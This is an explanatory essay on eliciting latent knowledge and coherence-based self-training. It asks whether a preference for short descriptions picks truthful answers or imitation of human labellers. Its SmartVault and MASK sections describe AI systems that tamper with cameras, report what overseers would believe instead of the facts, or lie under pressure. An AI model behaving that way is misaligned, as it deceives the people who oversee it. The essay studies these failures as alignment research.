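# Does simplicity-regularized self-training make a model truthful, or make it say what humans would say?

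## What is the question, and what are the two possible answers?

Self-training improves a machine-learning model using answers the model itself produced, without any new labels from outside. In language models, it often works by majority vote. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method in which the current model answers each question several times, the most common final result is treated as the correct label, and the model is rewarded for matching it. The process then repeats with the updated model. This can work because the most common answer tends to be right more often than any single answer. But if the model makes the same mistake each time, the label will be wrong too. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says this kind of consensus gives "no independent guarantee of correctness".

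A model could come to agree with itself on many different sets of answers, so something has to pick out the good ones. A policy here means a choice of one answer for every question in a set. A hundred yes-or-no questions allow about 10³⁰ policies. A natural way to choose among them is to prefer policies with a short description, because true answers all come from one world and so constrain each other. For example, a train's arrival time follows from its departure time and the length of the journey. A false departure time forces further false answers or leaves a contradiction, and a contradiction takes extra words to describe. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) even write that optimizing for joint plausibility across many related questions "is equivalent to actually being truthful".

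But human opinion is coherent too, mistakes included. A model trained on a large part of what people write has detailed information about how people answer questions, and "say what a person would say" also looks like a short rule. The question is whether a preference for short descriptions selects that rule or "say what is true". The difference is hard to see on everyday questions, so the discussion usually starts from an invented case.

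### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that runs the SmartVault, a building that uses many sensors and actuators to guard a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot follow most of what the actuators do. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. The AI searches over many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

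Some of those sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a robber has taken the real one. They all look the same on screen. But to predict the footage reliably, the predictor has to model what happens in the room, including any tampering, because the tampering determines what the camera shows. So the information the owner needs is somewhere inside the predictor. To extract it, the designers attach a reporter, a second output that can read the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to judge with confidence, and hope that it keeps answering correctly on scenes that people cannot judge.

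This training could produce a reporter that translates the predictor's internal representation into human terms, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. For example, the predictor may store what is at every point in space, with no single item for "the diamond is in the vault". The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and converts its location into a human category, such as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. Its answers make up the truthful policy, which gives each question the answer that the model's own picture of the world implies.

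Another reporter uses little of that computation and instead predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. The 2021 report calls it the human simulator, and its answers make up the human-imitating policy. The direct translator reports what the human *should* believe, whereas the human simulator reports what the human *would* believe after watching the video. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses both names in the same sense.

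| What happens in the vault | Truthful policy: is the diamond there? | Human-imitating policy: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a robber in plain view | Yes | Yes |
| A robber walks out with the diamond in plain view | No | No |
| A robber takes the diamond behind a fake image that fools the camera | No | Yes |
| The diamond is safe, but a glare on the lens misleads the viewer | Yes | No |

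Training scenes look like the top two rows, where people judge correctly and the policies agree. Both reporters get a perfect score on these scenes, so the labels give no basis for choosing between them. If scenes like the bottom row end up in the training set, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the labeller's mistake and the direct translator does not.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback contains no errors. The theorem applies to strategies that are indifferent between agents that perform equally well. A strategy that prefers short descriptions is not indifferent between them, so it might favour an honest agent, but it might also favour a dishonest one.

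*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an online post about the 2021 problem, points out that the human simulator need not aim to please anyone. It has learned to reason from the footage by itself, roughly as a person would, because that may be simpler than finding the right place to look in a large and alien predictor. Human imitation is the best-studied case of a reporter that reasons by itself, but the same post adds that a reporter could also do so in concepts no human uses, match every human-level answer and still fail on harder questions.

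The problem also arises outside the vault example. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes an AI that buys a stock because it has inferred, from long talks between executives, that a merger is coming. When asked about the company, a truthful policy mentions the merger, while a human-imitating policy gives the account that an outside observer would give.

The difference matters now because models produce results that no labeller could have supplied. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in roughly 17 million lines of code. Software can check a formal proof step by step, but most questions have no such checker, and the value of a model's answer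 to them depends on which policy training selected.

### Truth, belief and opinion

A "truthful" policy, in the narrow sense used here, reports what the model believes, even if the model is wrong. For example, if the predictor is wrong about where the diamond is, an accurate report of its belief will be false. The human-imitating policy may even be right more often on subjects where people know more than the model does. Friedl and colleagues, like much of the literature, use "honesty" for accurate reporting of one's beliefs and distinguish it from truthfulness.

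One of their examples can show a difference between what a person would say, what a program believes and what is true. A program answers questions about the weather from the readings of a single station. The station's wind gauge jams and shows no wind from then on, and the program learns of the fault. A person who sees only the station's report would say the air is still. The program might guess from the temperature and rainfall that the wind is strong. The actual wind could be a light breeze, in which case a reporter that perfectly conveyed the program's belief would give the wrong answer.

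Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured part of this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement and recorded what it said. Then they asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as its belief, and checked whether the statement made under pressure matched that belief. Accuracy here means agreement between belief and fact, and a lie is a statement that departs from the model's belief and is made so that someone will accept it. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Those models are old by now, and pressure to lie differs from imitating human error. But the result shows that a model's beliefs can become more accurate without a matching improvement in what it says.

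These figures depend on a definition of belief, and researchers define it differently. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. Christiano and colleagues decline to give a formal definition, but roughly, they say a model knows a fact if some feature of its computation robustly tracks that fact and the model does its task better because of it. These definitions give opposite results for a human simulator. It consistently says that the diamond is safe, even when nothing pushes it to deceive, so it believes this by the behavioural definition, but by the internal definition it knows about the robber. An experiment that measures belief only by behaviour could therefore count a human-imitating policy as truthful.

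### A third outcome

Self-training can also produce answers that agree with one another but match neither the model's beliefs nor anyone's opinion. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on science problems with its own majority vote as the reward. By step 846 it was answering "0" to unrelated questions. One asked for a sucrose solution, which needs 68.4 grams of sugar, and another asked for the top speed of a wheel, which is a formula. The model's working contained the correct results, but its final answer was still 0. It received the full reward because every sample agreed.

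Hardly any policy is shorter to describe than "always answer 0", so shortness alone cannot explain why self-training works when it does.

A consistent falsehood can also be far more plausible than a column of zeros. Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method might settle on something like a conspiracy theory, which is consistent but wrong. They reply that the search for coherent answers starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict a vast amount of text and gives a low probability to answers that clash with that text. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one correct set of answers. Their reply is good against eccentric falsehoods but weaker against popular ones, which clash with much less of the text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) cites the finding that language models repeat falsehoods common among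 humans, and describes this as consistent with a training objective that "carries no prior toward truth".

### What "short" means

Description length is a number of bits, and it depends on a code. Suppose a model considers eight answers to a question equally likely. Picking one of them out takes three yes-or-no choices, so an answer with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits. The general rule is

L(x) = −log₂ P(x)

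where P is the prior, the probabilities fixed in advance. An answer with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/1024 costs 10. Under a different prior the same answer has a different price. Nothing is short in itself.

The idea that learning amounts to finding short descriptions goes by the name of the minimum description length principle, or MDL. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from the observation that any regularity in data allows one to compress it. A string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 over and over shrinks to a one-line program; 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly do not shrink at all. In its simplest version, the two-part code, MDL chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

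L(H) + L(D|H)

that is, the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data D once the hypothesis is in hand. Take a scatter of points and look for a curve. A straight line is cheap to state but leaves large deviations to write down. A curve that wriggles through every point leaves none, and its coefficients are expensive. The cheapest total usually lies in between.

In the SmartVault, H is the reporter's rule for answering and D is the set of human labels. If the labels are correct, both rules reproduce them exactly, so the second term, L(D|H), is zero and the choice depends only on L(H). If some labels are wrong, the truthful rule needs a list of exceptions to reproduce them, while the human-imitating rule does not. MDL does not guarantee that the rule it selects is true. Grünwald explicitly describes the preference for simple hypotheses as a strategy for learning from limited data,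 not a claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

People who argue about the "simplest" policy often measure simplicity differently. One measure is program length, the number of bits needed to specify the procedure that produces the answers. Its ideal form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data, which no algorithm can compute in general. When Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty on the reporter's complexity, they mean program length. The predictor already exists, so the penalty counts only what the reporter must add to it.

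Answer code length is the number of bits needed to write down the answers under a prior, regardless of the procedure that produced them. Qiu and colleagues work with this quantity. They define a policy's coherence as the log-probability that a prior gives to the whole policy, so higher coherence means fewer bits. Because the prior applies to the whole combination of answers, the most probable combination may not include the most popular answer to any single question. Their toy example uses a prior over the sauces people take with burgers and with fries. Mayonnaise on both has probability 0.3 and takes 1.74 bits. Mustard on the burger with ketchup on the fries has probability 0.175 and takes 2.51 bits, even though mustard and ketchup are each more popular than mayonnaise for their own dish (0.35 against 0.3).

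The two lengths can differ greatly. A short program can print any number of digits of π, but under a prior that treats all ten digits as equally likely, each digit takes about 3.3 bits, so a thousand take more than 3,300. A program written from scratch has to store the capitals of a hundred countries, because no compact rule generates the names, but a pretrained language model can encode them in very few bits because it assigns nearly all of them high probability. The policy "always answer 0" has a tiny program, yet under a fixed pretrained prior the first few zeros take many bits, because 0 is an implausible weight for sugar, and later zeros take few bits only once the pattern is established. Showing that the direct translator needs a shorter program than the human simulator therefore doesn't establish whether a pretrained model can encode the truthful answers in fewer bits.

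## How does training on a model's own answers become a search for short descriptions?

Qiu and colleagues argue that several forms of self-training amount, exactly or roughly, to a search for the policy with the smallest answer code length, even though training a model on its own majority vote doesn't involve measuring any lengths. Coherence links self-training to this search. They show how to compute coherence, how to search for more coherent policies, and what a preference for coherence guarantees about accuracy, though whether "accuracy" means truth depends on who supplied the labels.

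### Coherence, one answer at a time

Nobody could tabulate the probabilities of all possible policies. But a language model can price any single policy by going through it in order. If the policy's answers are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, its coherence is

χ(π) = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Each term in χ is the log-probability the model assigns to the next answer after seeing the earlier ones, either as examples in its prompt or as training data. No probability exceeds 1, so χ is never positive, and −χ is the number of bits needed to describe the policy.

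In the earlier toy prior over sauces, a diner puts mayonnaise on the burger with probability 0.3 and, having done so, always puts it on the fries too. The chain gives log₂ 0.3 + log₂ 1 = −1.74 + 0 = −1.74. Mustard on the burger has probability 0.35, and half of the mustard eaters choose ketchup for their fries, so that policy comes to log₂ 0.35 + log₂ 0.5 = −1.51 − 1 = −2.51. Mustard is the more probable first answer, but mayonnaise scores higher overall because it makes the second answer certain. Starting with the fries gives the same totals.

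Coherence would be ill-defined if it depended on the order of the questions. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, it never does. Order does matter somewhat for a language model, because shuffling the examples in its prompt or its training data changes its predictions. Qiu and colleagues treat prompting and fine-tuning as approximations to Bayesian inference and admit that nobody knows how good the approximation is.

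*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) uses the word "coherence" differently. Its method moves a model into a set of coherent models while keeping it as close as possible to the original. This differs from a policy's log-probability under a prior, and the paper's guarantees don't carry over.

### The search

Answering each question with its most probable answer misses the mayonnaise policy, and checking every policy is hopeless. Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method that explores a joint distribution by redrawing one component at a time:

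1. Start with any policy, that is, one answer for every question.
2. Pick a question at random and delete its answer.
3. Give the model all the other questions with their current answers, and obtain its probabilities for the missing one.
4. Raise those probabilities to the power β (the inverse temperature), rescale them so that they sum to 1, and draw a new answer.
5. Put the new answer in place and go back to step 2.

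Their theorem states that, in the long run, this procedure visits each policy with a probability proportional to 2^(βχ). The proof uses the fact that the questions can be taken in any order. If the question being revised comes last, two policies that differ only in that answer share every earlier term, so their coherence differs by exactly the difference between the log-probabilities in step 3. Moves between the two policies therefore balance when each is visited in proportion to its 2^(βχ).

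A large β turns sampling into a search for the shortest description. With β = 1, the procedure samples from the prior and produces mayonnaise on both dishes 30% of the time. This rises to 68% with β = 4 and 98% with β = 10.

In the toy prior, nobody combines mayonnaise with any other sauce. A run that starts with mustard and ketchup changes one dish at a time, so it can't reach the most coherent policy without passing through a combination that has probability zero. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by giving every combination at least a small probability. Suppose each combination that had probability zero now gets 0.001. From mustard and ketchup, the chance that the next draw brings in mayonnaise is then about 1 in 350 at β = 1 and about 1 in 2 billion at β = 4. The theorem holds in both cases because it concerns an infinite run. Raising β makes the best policy dominate in the long run, but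 it also makes that policy harder to find in a finite run. The result of a finite run can therefore depend on the starting point, which in self-training is usually the answers the model already gives.

Fine-tuning a model for every redraw would take far too much compute. A variant that needs less compute trains on a random portion of the current answers, redraws all the others at once, and starts each round from the original model. Qiu and colleagues applied the same method to school mathematics problems, with prompting in place of fine-tuning.

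### Debate, bootstrapping and internal coherence maximization

When Qiu and colleagues first posted their theory in January 2026, they claimed that debate, bootstrapping and internal coherence maximization were "all special cases" of coherence optimization. In the version later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they call only debate an exact instance and describe the other two as close relatives. The differences between those two methods and coherence optimization affect which policy is selected.

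In their version of debate, the two questions are why a proposition is correct and why it is incorrect. A separate copy of the model argues each side and rewrites its argument in response to the opponent's latest one. This is Gibbs sampling with two questions. There is no judge, whereas debate usually ends with a judge's verdict. The result is a pair of arguments in which each side anticipates the other well, but the procedure doesn't determine whether the proposition is true.

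The claim of exactness needs a small correction. It holds if the debaters take turns, but in the algorithm as printed they reply simultaneously. *Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2011) describes earlier parallel schedules that do not guarantee convergence to the intended distribution. In the sauce example, if both dishes change at once, each in response to the other's previous sauce, the two current choices become independent in the long run. At β = 1, mayonnaise then appears on both dishes about 9% of the time instead of 30%, and on just one dish about 42% of the time, even though the prior almost rules that out.

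In bootstrapping, the model answers the questions in order, using its earlier answers as examples and never revising them. At β = 1 this follows the chain rule of probability, so it samples policies correctly. Qiu and colleagues prove that near β = 1 the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from 1, assuming that distant questions hardly affect each other. Farther from 1, the error can be large. In the sauce example at β = 4, sharpening the first choice lowers the probability of mayonnaise from 30% to 21%, because mustard is more popular on burgers, whereas sharpening the whole policy raises it to 68%. Majority voting sharpens each question separately and also leans towards the answer that is most popular on its own.

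Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization, or ICM, as a way to label data without human help. The model receives claims such as a proposed solution to a mathematics problem, and the method searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(label i | all the other labels) − (number of contradictions)

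They call the sum mutual predictability, and α sets its weight. Maximizing it alone can produce bad solutions. For example, if every claim is labeled "true", each label is easy to predict from the rest. The contradiction count excludes such solutions with simple rules, for instance that two different final answers to the same problem cannot both be correct.

The search begins with random labels for a few examples, typically eight. At each step the algorithm picks an example, assigns it the label to which the model gives the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the new set of labels if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the new set with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T shrinks over time, so that early on the search can move away from a poor set. Wen and colleagues found that the search often got stuck when it started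 with every example labelled, whether at random or with the model's unaided guesses.

ICM matched training on correct labels in some tests, but its objective differs from coherence in a way that matters for false answers. Coherence predicts each answer from the earlier ones, so improbable early answers lower the score. ICM's objective uses mutual predictability, which predicts each answer from all the others. Mayonnaise on both dishes then scores 0, the highest possible value, because each half implies the other. A set of answers can also score 0 when the model gives the whole set a probability of only 1 in 1,024, as long as every answer follows with certainty from the rest. A self-contained conspiracy theory is roughly like this. The coherence of such a set is −10, but its mutual predictability is still 0 because that measure doesn't penalize a set for being improbable as a whole.

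Qiu and colleagues argue that the two objectives nearly agree when there are many questions and a few answers are enough to fix the model's predictions for the rest. Those first few answers then account for only a small part of the total description length. This is a fair claim about totals, but if two policies are about equally predictable after their first few answers, the description length of those first answers may be the only difference between them.

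Neither objective can find a concept that the prior lacks. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in a pretrained model ties a poem's quality to the sun. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that self-improvement can't create new information and only changes which of the model's existing information comes out.

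### What the bound guarantees, and about whom

So far nothing connects coherence with accuracy. Qiu and colleagues make the connection in a setting where a learner has N labelled questions, a random sample from a larger set, and has to answer all of them. It picks the policy with the highest value of

(share of labels matched) − √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where L is the policy's code length, −χ, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. (In the main text the last term has a minus sign. The appendix has the plus sign that the argument needs.) Their theorem states that with probability 1 − δ, every policy's accuracy on the whole set lies within this penalty of its accuracy on the labelled sample. The intuition is about luck. A bad policy can match the labels by accident, and the more policies compete, the likelier such an accident becomes. But probabilities sum to 1, so at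 most 4,096 policies can cost 12 bits or less, and short policies have few chances to be lucky.

The theorem holds for "any given ground-truth" policy, and the proof does not require that policy's answers to be true. The ground-truth policy is whatever produced the labels, so if people wrote the labels, the ground truth is what people say.

For example, suppose the truthful policy takes 12 bits to describe, the human-imitating policy takes 8, and there are N = 100 labels with δ = 0.05. The penalties are then about 0.386 and 0.330. If an infallible source wrote the labels, the truthful policy matches all of them, but its penalty is 0.056 higher. It therefore has a better total score only if people would have got at least six of the 100 labelled questions wrong.

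| Labels | Score of the truthful policy | Score of the human-imitating policy |
|---|---|---|
| All correct; people would err on 3% | 0.614 | 0.640 |
| All correct; people would err on 10% | 0.614 | 0.570 |
| Written by people who err on 10% | 0.514 | 0.670 |

With human-written labels, the truthful policy cannot score better than the human-imitating policy at these lengths, because the human-imitating policy matches every label and is shorter. Adding more labels of the same kind only shrinks the penalties, and the truthful policy also scores lower on accuracy wherever people err. Adding more *correct* labels does help. With 10,000 of them, the error rate above which the truthful policy scores better drops to about 0.56%.

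Qiu and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the winner's accuracy. The ground-truth policy matches its own labels perfectly, so another policy can beat it only by having a smaller penalty. The winner is therefore never longer than the ground truth, and its accuracy is at least 1 minus twice the ground truth's penalty. For the 12-bit truthful policy and correct labels, the bound is about 23%. For the 8-bit human policy and human labels, accuracy means agreement with people, and the bound is 34%. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee of imitation than of truth in this example because the human policy is shorter.

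These floors are low, considering that random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, and they were calculated with favorably short description lengths. If the ground truth takes 50 bits to describe, which is half a bit for each of a hundred answers, the floor with 100 labels falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The formula can still be used to choose between policies, but the theorem no longer justifies the choice.

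A bound that assumes labels are drawn at random from all the questions does not apply to the SmartVault, however many labels there are. People label only the scenes they can judge, but the owner needs answers about scenes they cannot judge.

### Which prior is best?

The price of a policy depends on the prior, so Qiu and colleagues ask which prior gives the best guarantee. Their answer, Theorem 5.5 in the paper, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits one pays for encoding answers from one source with a code built for another. Let D be the distribution that generates the ground-truth policies, let P be the prior, and let Q be any distribution over policies. Leaving out a correction that vanishes in the limit, they show that with probability 1 − δ the chosen policy's accuracy is at least

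(average accuracy under Q) − √(2 log₂(1/δ) / N) − √(2 / (N log₂(1/δ))) · (H(Q) + KL(Q‖P))

H(Q), the entropy, measures how spread out Q is. The printed theorem has the opposite sign in front of H(Q), which conflicts with the first steps of its own proof, but the conclusion still holds because H(Q) does not depend on the prior. If Q is D, or a sharpened version of D, the best prior is the one with the smallest divergence from Q. The best guarantee therefore comes from penalising length using the most accurate available model of the source of the answers. Qiu and colleagues say that, for language, this is the pretrained model.

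The prior that gives the best lower bound on accuracy need not give the best accuracy. The proof also requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the code lengths involved. For a 12-bit policy, it might have to be 120, which makes δ about 10⁻³⁶. With 100 labels, the first subtracted term is then 1.55, so the lower bound is below zero. Reducing that term to 0.05 takes about 100,000 labels. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption strong. They also state in the published version that experiments have not yet established the optimality claim, and that a fair test would compare coherence with other penalties using the same amount of compute.

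The definition of accuracy matters more than any of this for the choice between truth and imitation. The theorem defines accuracy relative to policies drawn from D, so the best prior is the best model of whatever D generates. The same reasoning applies whether D generates correct answers or what people say. Calling a pretrained model the best available prior for truth therefore also requires assuming that human text is a good enough stand-in for the facts.

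### Why it might work without labels

The Gibbs procedure contains no term for matching labels at all. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it doesn't need one, because the prior already contains the labels. Write A for the answers to the new questions and B for the data the model has already learned from. Probability theory gives

log₂ P(A | B) + log₂ P(B) = log₂ P(A) + log₂ P(B | A)

The old data B are fixed, so log₂ P(B) is constant, and making the new answers as coherent as possible for the trained model is the same as maximising the sum on the right. The first term is large when the new answers have a short description for a learner that starts from nothing. The second is large when such a learner could predict the old data after seeing only the new answers, so B takes the place of the labels used before.

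That much is an identity, at least for an ideal Bayesian learner. In Conjecture 5.9, Qiu and colleagues also propose that maximising coherence alone becomes equivalent to the earlier rule, accuracy minus penalty, if the number of new questions is right. The proposed number grows with the size of the old data and with the inverse square of the error rate on them. Suppose old data take half a bit per item, new answers take one bit each, and the error rate is 10%. The formula then gives about six new questions for every old item. The argument is heuristic because it assumes that log-likelihood rises linearly with accuracy and that gains in fit bring diminishing returns as the answers get longer, so it is best to rely only on the identity.

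For a language model, B is mostly text that people wrote, so training selects new answers partly by how well they would predict human writing. On many subjects, truthful answers predict it well, because people often describe the world correctly. But where most of the text repeats a mistake, the mistaken answer predicts it better. If the new questions concern something people have hardly written about, B gives little guidance, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of accuracy can then be arbitrarily large. These are often the questions where we would want a model that knows more than its labellers.

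### Is it enough to beat the average?

Requiring only that truthful answers be more coherent than the average policy under the prior is a weak condition, because nearly every policy is incoherent. The condition is sensible when labels also help select the policy. The preference for coherence then rules out incoherent policies that happen to fit the labels, and the labels rule out coherent policies that are wrong.

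Take the labels away and the condition is too weak. Keep the 12-bit truthful policy and the 8-bit human-imitating one, and suppose the remaining probability is spread evenly over about a million other policies at 20 bits each. Truth beats the average by 8 bits. The Gibbs procedure then settles on each kind of policy with these probabilities:

| β | Human-imitating | Truthful | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
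| 1 | 0.39% | 0.024% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 0.37% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 99.998% | 0.0015% | almost 0 |

Raising β from 1 to 2 multiplies the probability of the truthful policy by 15, because that policy is shorter than average. Raising β again to 4 divides the probability by about 240. Without labels, the search ends at the single shortest policy, so the truthful policy has to be shorter than every rival, including any that nobody thought to write down.

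An experimenter who tracked only accuracy might well miss this. People are right about most everyday questions, so a move from jumbled answers to human ones would make the model much more truthful. But that gain would not show that training was heading for the truthful policy, or that the model would keep improving after reaching the limit of what people know.

### Coherent but false

The shortest policy could also be a consistent set of false answers. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model assigns low probability to claims that conflict with its training text, and that models which reason better will detect contradictions the text does not make obvious. As a historical example, they write that the moral defence of slavery failed because it was inconsistent with later ideas, such as universal human rights.

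The history is mixed evidence. By their own account, something new exposed the incoherence, and a model that trains on its own answers receives no new observations. It can still work out consequences of what it has already absorbed, so the point about reasoning has some force. Whether this favors truth over imitation depends on what coherence measures.

Description length measures how predictable the answers are, not whether they are logically consistent. Suppose most people agree that opposites attract, and most also agree that like seeks like. These claims about couples conflict, but both are predictable as records of what people say, so a model that has learned the proverbs can encode them in very few bits. A policy that imitates humans can therefore contain any number of contradictions without penalty, as long as they are common ones. Better reasoning would lengthen that policy's description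 only if the prior scored the answers as claims about the world rather than as reports of what people say.

Which reading the prior favors also depends on the answers already given. After ten popular misconceptions, a good predictor will predict an eleventh, and the same is true of careful corrections. Once either pattern is established, continuing it takes few bits. Over many questions, which pattern has the shorter description therefore depends more on the bits needed per answer than on the bits needed to establish the pattern. If truthful answers start 4 bits behind but each takes a tenth of a bit less, they draw level after 40 questions and lead from then on. If each takes a tenth of a bit more, because the model is less certain of what is true than of what people believe, they fall further behind with every question.

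## Is truthful answering or human imitation shorter to describe?

The examples in the last section assumed that the truthful policy takes 12 bits to describe and the human-imitating policy takes 8. In 2021, Paul Christiano argued both that the truthful policy is shorter and that the human-imitating one is. He compared them by program length, and the result depends on what a program can use without adding to its length.

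### A pointer or a dictionary

Suppose a model watches several days of video and then answers questions about the future, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People write the training answers after seeing what happened. To do well, the model needs a detailed world model, which takes N bits to describe. Christiano set N at a trillion as an illustration. Truthful answering and human imitation both need this world model, so N cancels out when we compare their description lengths.

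A world model that can predict Alice can also predict the people who write the training answers. The human-imitating policy therefore needs only a pointer to the part of the world model that represents what those people enter into the training set, for which Christiano allowed 1,000 bits. The truthful policy has to translate the model's own representation into words, so it needs rules for what counts as a train, a home or a journey. Natural language contains a lot of arbitrary detail that no short rule generates, and Christiano allowed 10,000 bits for the translation. The totals are N + 1,000 bits for imitation and N + 10,000 bits for truth.

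The truthful policy takes longer to describe because its description has to include the meanings of words twice. The simulated people inside the world model already know what "train" means, and the translation from the world model into language has to define it again.

Christiano made these numbers up, and nobody has measured the real ones. But a gap of even roughly this size would matter. With his numbers, a prior that halves a policy's probability for every extra bit favours imitation by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰. Adding any number of training examples on which the two policies agree doesn't change that factor.

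Later that year, Christiano and colleagues gave an argument for the opposite order, in which the direct translator is shorter to describe. It assumes that the reporter has no ready-made model of people to reuse. A human simulator then has to contain everything a person uses to interpret the video: the concepts, the relations between them, and a procedure for inferring what is happening. The direct translator is more like a dictionary that specifies how to find each human concept in the predictor. It can leave out how diamonds, doors and robbers interact because the predictor already models that.

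For example, suppose a person has 10,000 concepts, each linked to 50 others, and each link takes 10 bits to describe. The human model takes 5 million bits. A dictionary with 200 bits per concept takes 2 million, so truthful answering is shorter to describe. The advantage is much larger for a reporter that answers only one kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. It might need only five dictionary entries, or 1,000 bits. The human simulator still needs nearly the whole human model, because a person's conclusion about a diamond can depend on almost anything else they believe.

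If this is right, a penalty on the reporter's complexity would select the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mention familiar training techniques that might have this effect, such as early stopping or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Weight decay is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior over the parameters, so it also penalises description length under a particular code.

### What happens when the predictor grows

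Christiano and colleagues then gave a counterexample to their own proposal. The human model has a fixed size, but the dictionary gets longer the more the predictor's representation of the world differs from ours. In the example above, the two policies are equally long when each dictionary entry takes 500 bits, and imitation is shorter when entries take more. The reporter with only five entries stays shorter than imitation until each entry takes a million bits, but no known limit keeps entries below that size.

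Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that models the world in low-level physics and a reporter that has to output how many people are in a room. The translation is fairly easy if the predictor represents rigid bodies, and gets progressively harder if it represents molecules, atoms or fields. They acknowledge that the example is unrealistic and that the progression can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which a network's internal concepts don't line up with ours at any level. Even in 2021, they thought it plausible that translating the neural networks of the day would take a complex function.

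Christiano also gave a reason to expect the human model to be shorter to describe than the mapping between our picture of the world and the AI's. People may have formed their picture by looking for simple models that fit what they see, in which case a preference for short descriptions would favor it. Nothing similar has simplified the mapping. He called this argument shaky, and one weakness is that the mapping also contains information about people. We can infer much of the human world model from the AI's world model and the mapping, so if the penalty accounted for this, the length saved in describing the human model could offset the length of the mapping.

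### A worked case in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues worked out the counterexample in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and all other cells die or stay dead.

In the example, the predictor represents single cells. It starts with a probability for every history of the grid that obeys the rules, and removes the histories that conflict with what it has observed. People in this world observe only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they have inferred a few kinds of object from changes in those numbers. Type A has four cells and stays still. Type D has five cells, moves diagonally, and comes out of an "active" region on 2% of time steps.

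Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a D will be at a certain place at time 30. The truthful policy looks up the cell pattern for a D, which players of the game call a glider. It then adds up the probabilities of all histories in which that pattern appears at that place and time. The human-imitating policy takes the same histories but reduces each one to the totals that people would see. It then works out what probability people would infer from those totals and reports it.

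Most of the machinery is short to describe for both policies. The main difference is that the truthful policy needs a table of cell patterns, while the human-imitating policy needs a table of how objects behave. Christiano and colleagues assume that the pattern table grows in proportion to the number of cells in an object, while the behaviour table grows more slowly. For example, suppose a pattern takes one bit for each cell in the square that encloses it, and a behaviour takes 30 bits for movement and origin, plus enough bits to state the object's size.

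| Enclosing square | Cell pattern | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 bits | about 33 bits |
| 10 × 10 | 100 bits | about 37 bits |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 bits | about 43 bits |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 bits | about 50 bits |

Truthful answering is shorter to describe than human imitation for the glider, but imitation is shorter for anything much larger than 6 × 6. The predictor's laws fit in a few lines in every case, so a translation can be long even when the predictor is short to describe, as long as human objects are large and intricate in the predictor's terms.

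Assuming one bit per cell favors imitation, because many patterns have shorter descriptions than that. Large patterns often repeat smaller parts, so they can be described more briefly. Some patterns can also be identified by a search that is short to describe. For example, "the smallest pattern that travels" picks out the glider without listing its cells. But such a search may take far too long to run when the pattern is large.

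The people in the example also know very little about collisions. They need only one rule, that any two colliding objects produce an "active" region. If people knew the outcome of every kind of collision, 100 kinds of object would need about 5,000 collision rules but only 100 cell patterns. At 10 bits a rule, that adds 50,000 bits to the human model, so truthful answering stays shorter to describe until the average pattern takes more than 500 bits. The more people know about how things interact, the longer the description needed to imitate them from scratch.

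Christiano and colleagues were looking for any case in which a complexity penalty fails, so one possible case was enough. They don't estimate how common such cases are.

### Why set aside the people already in the predictor?

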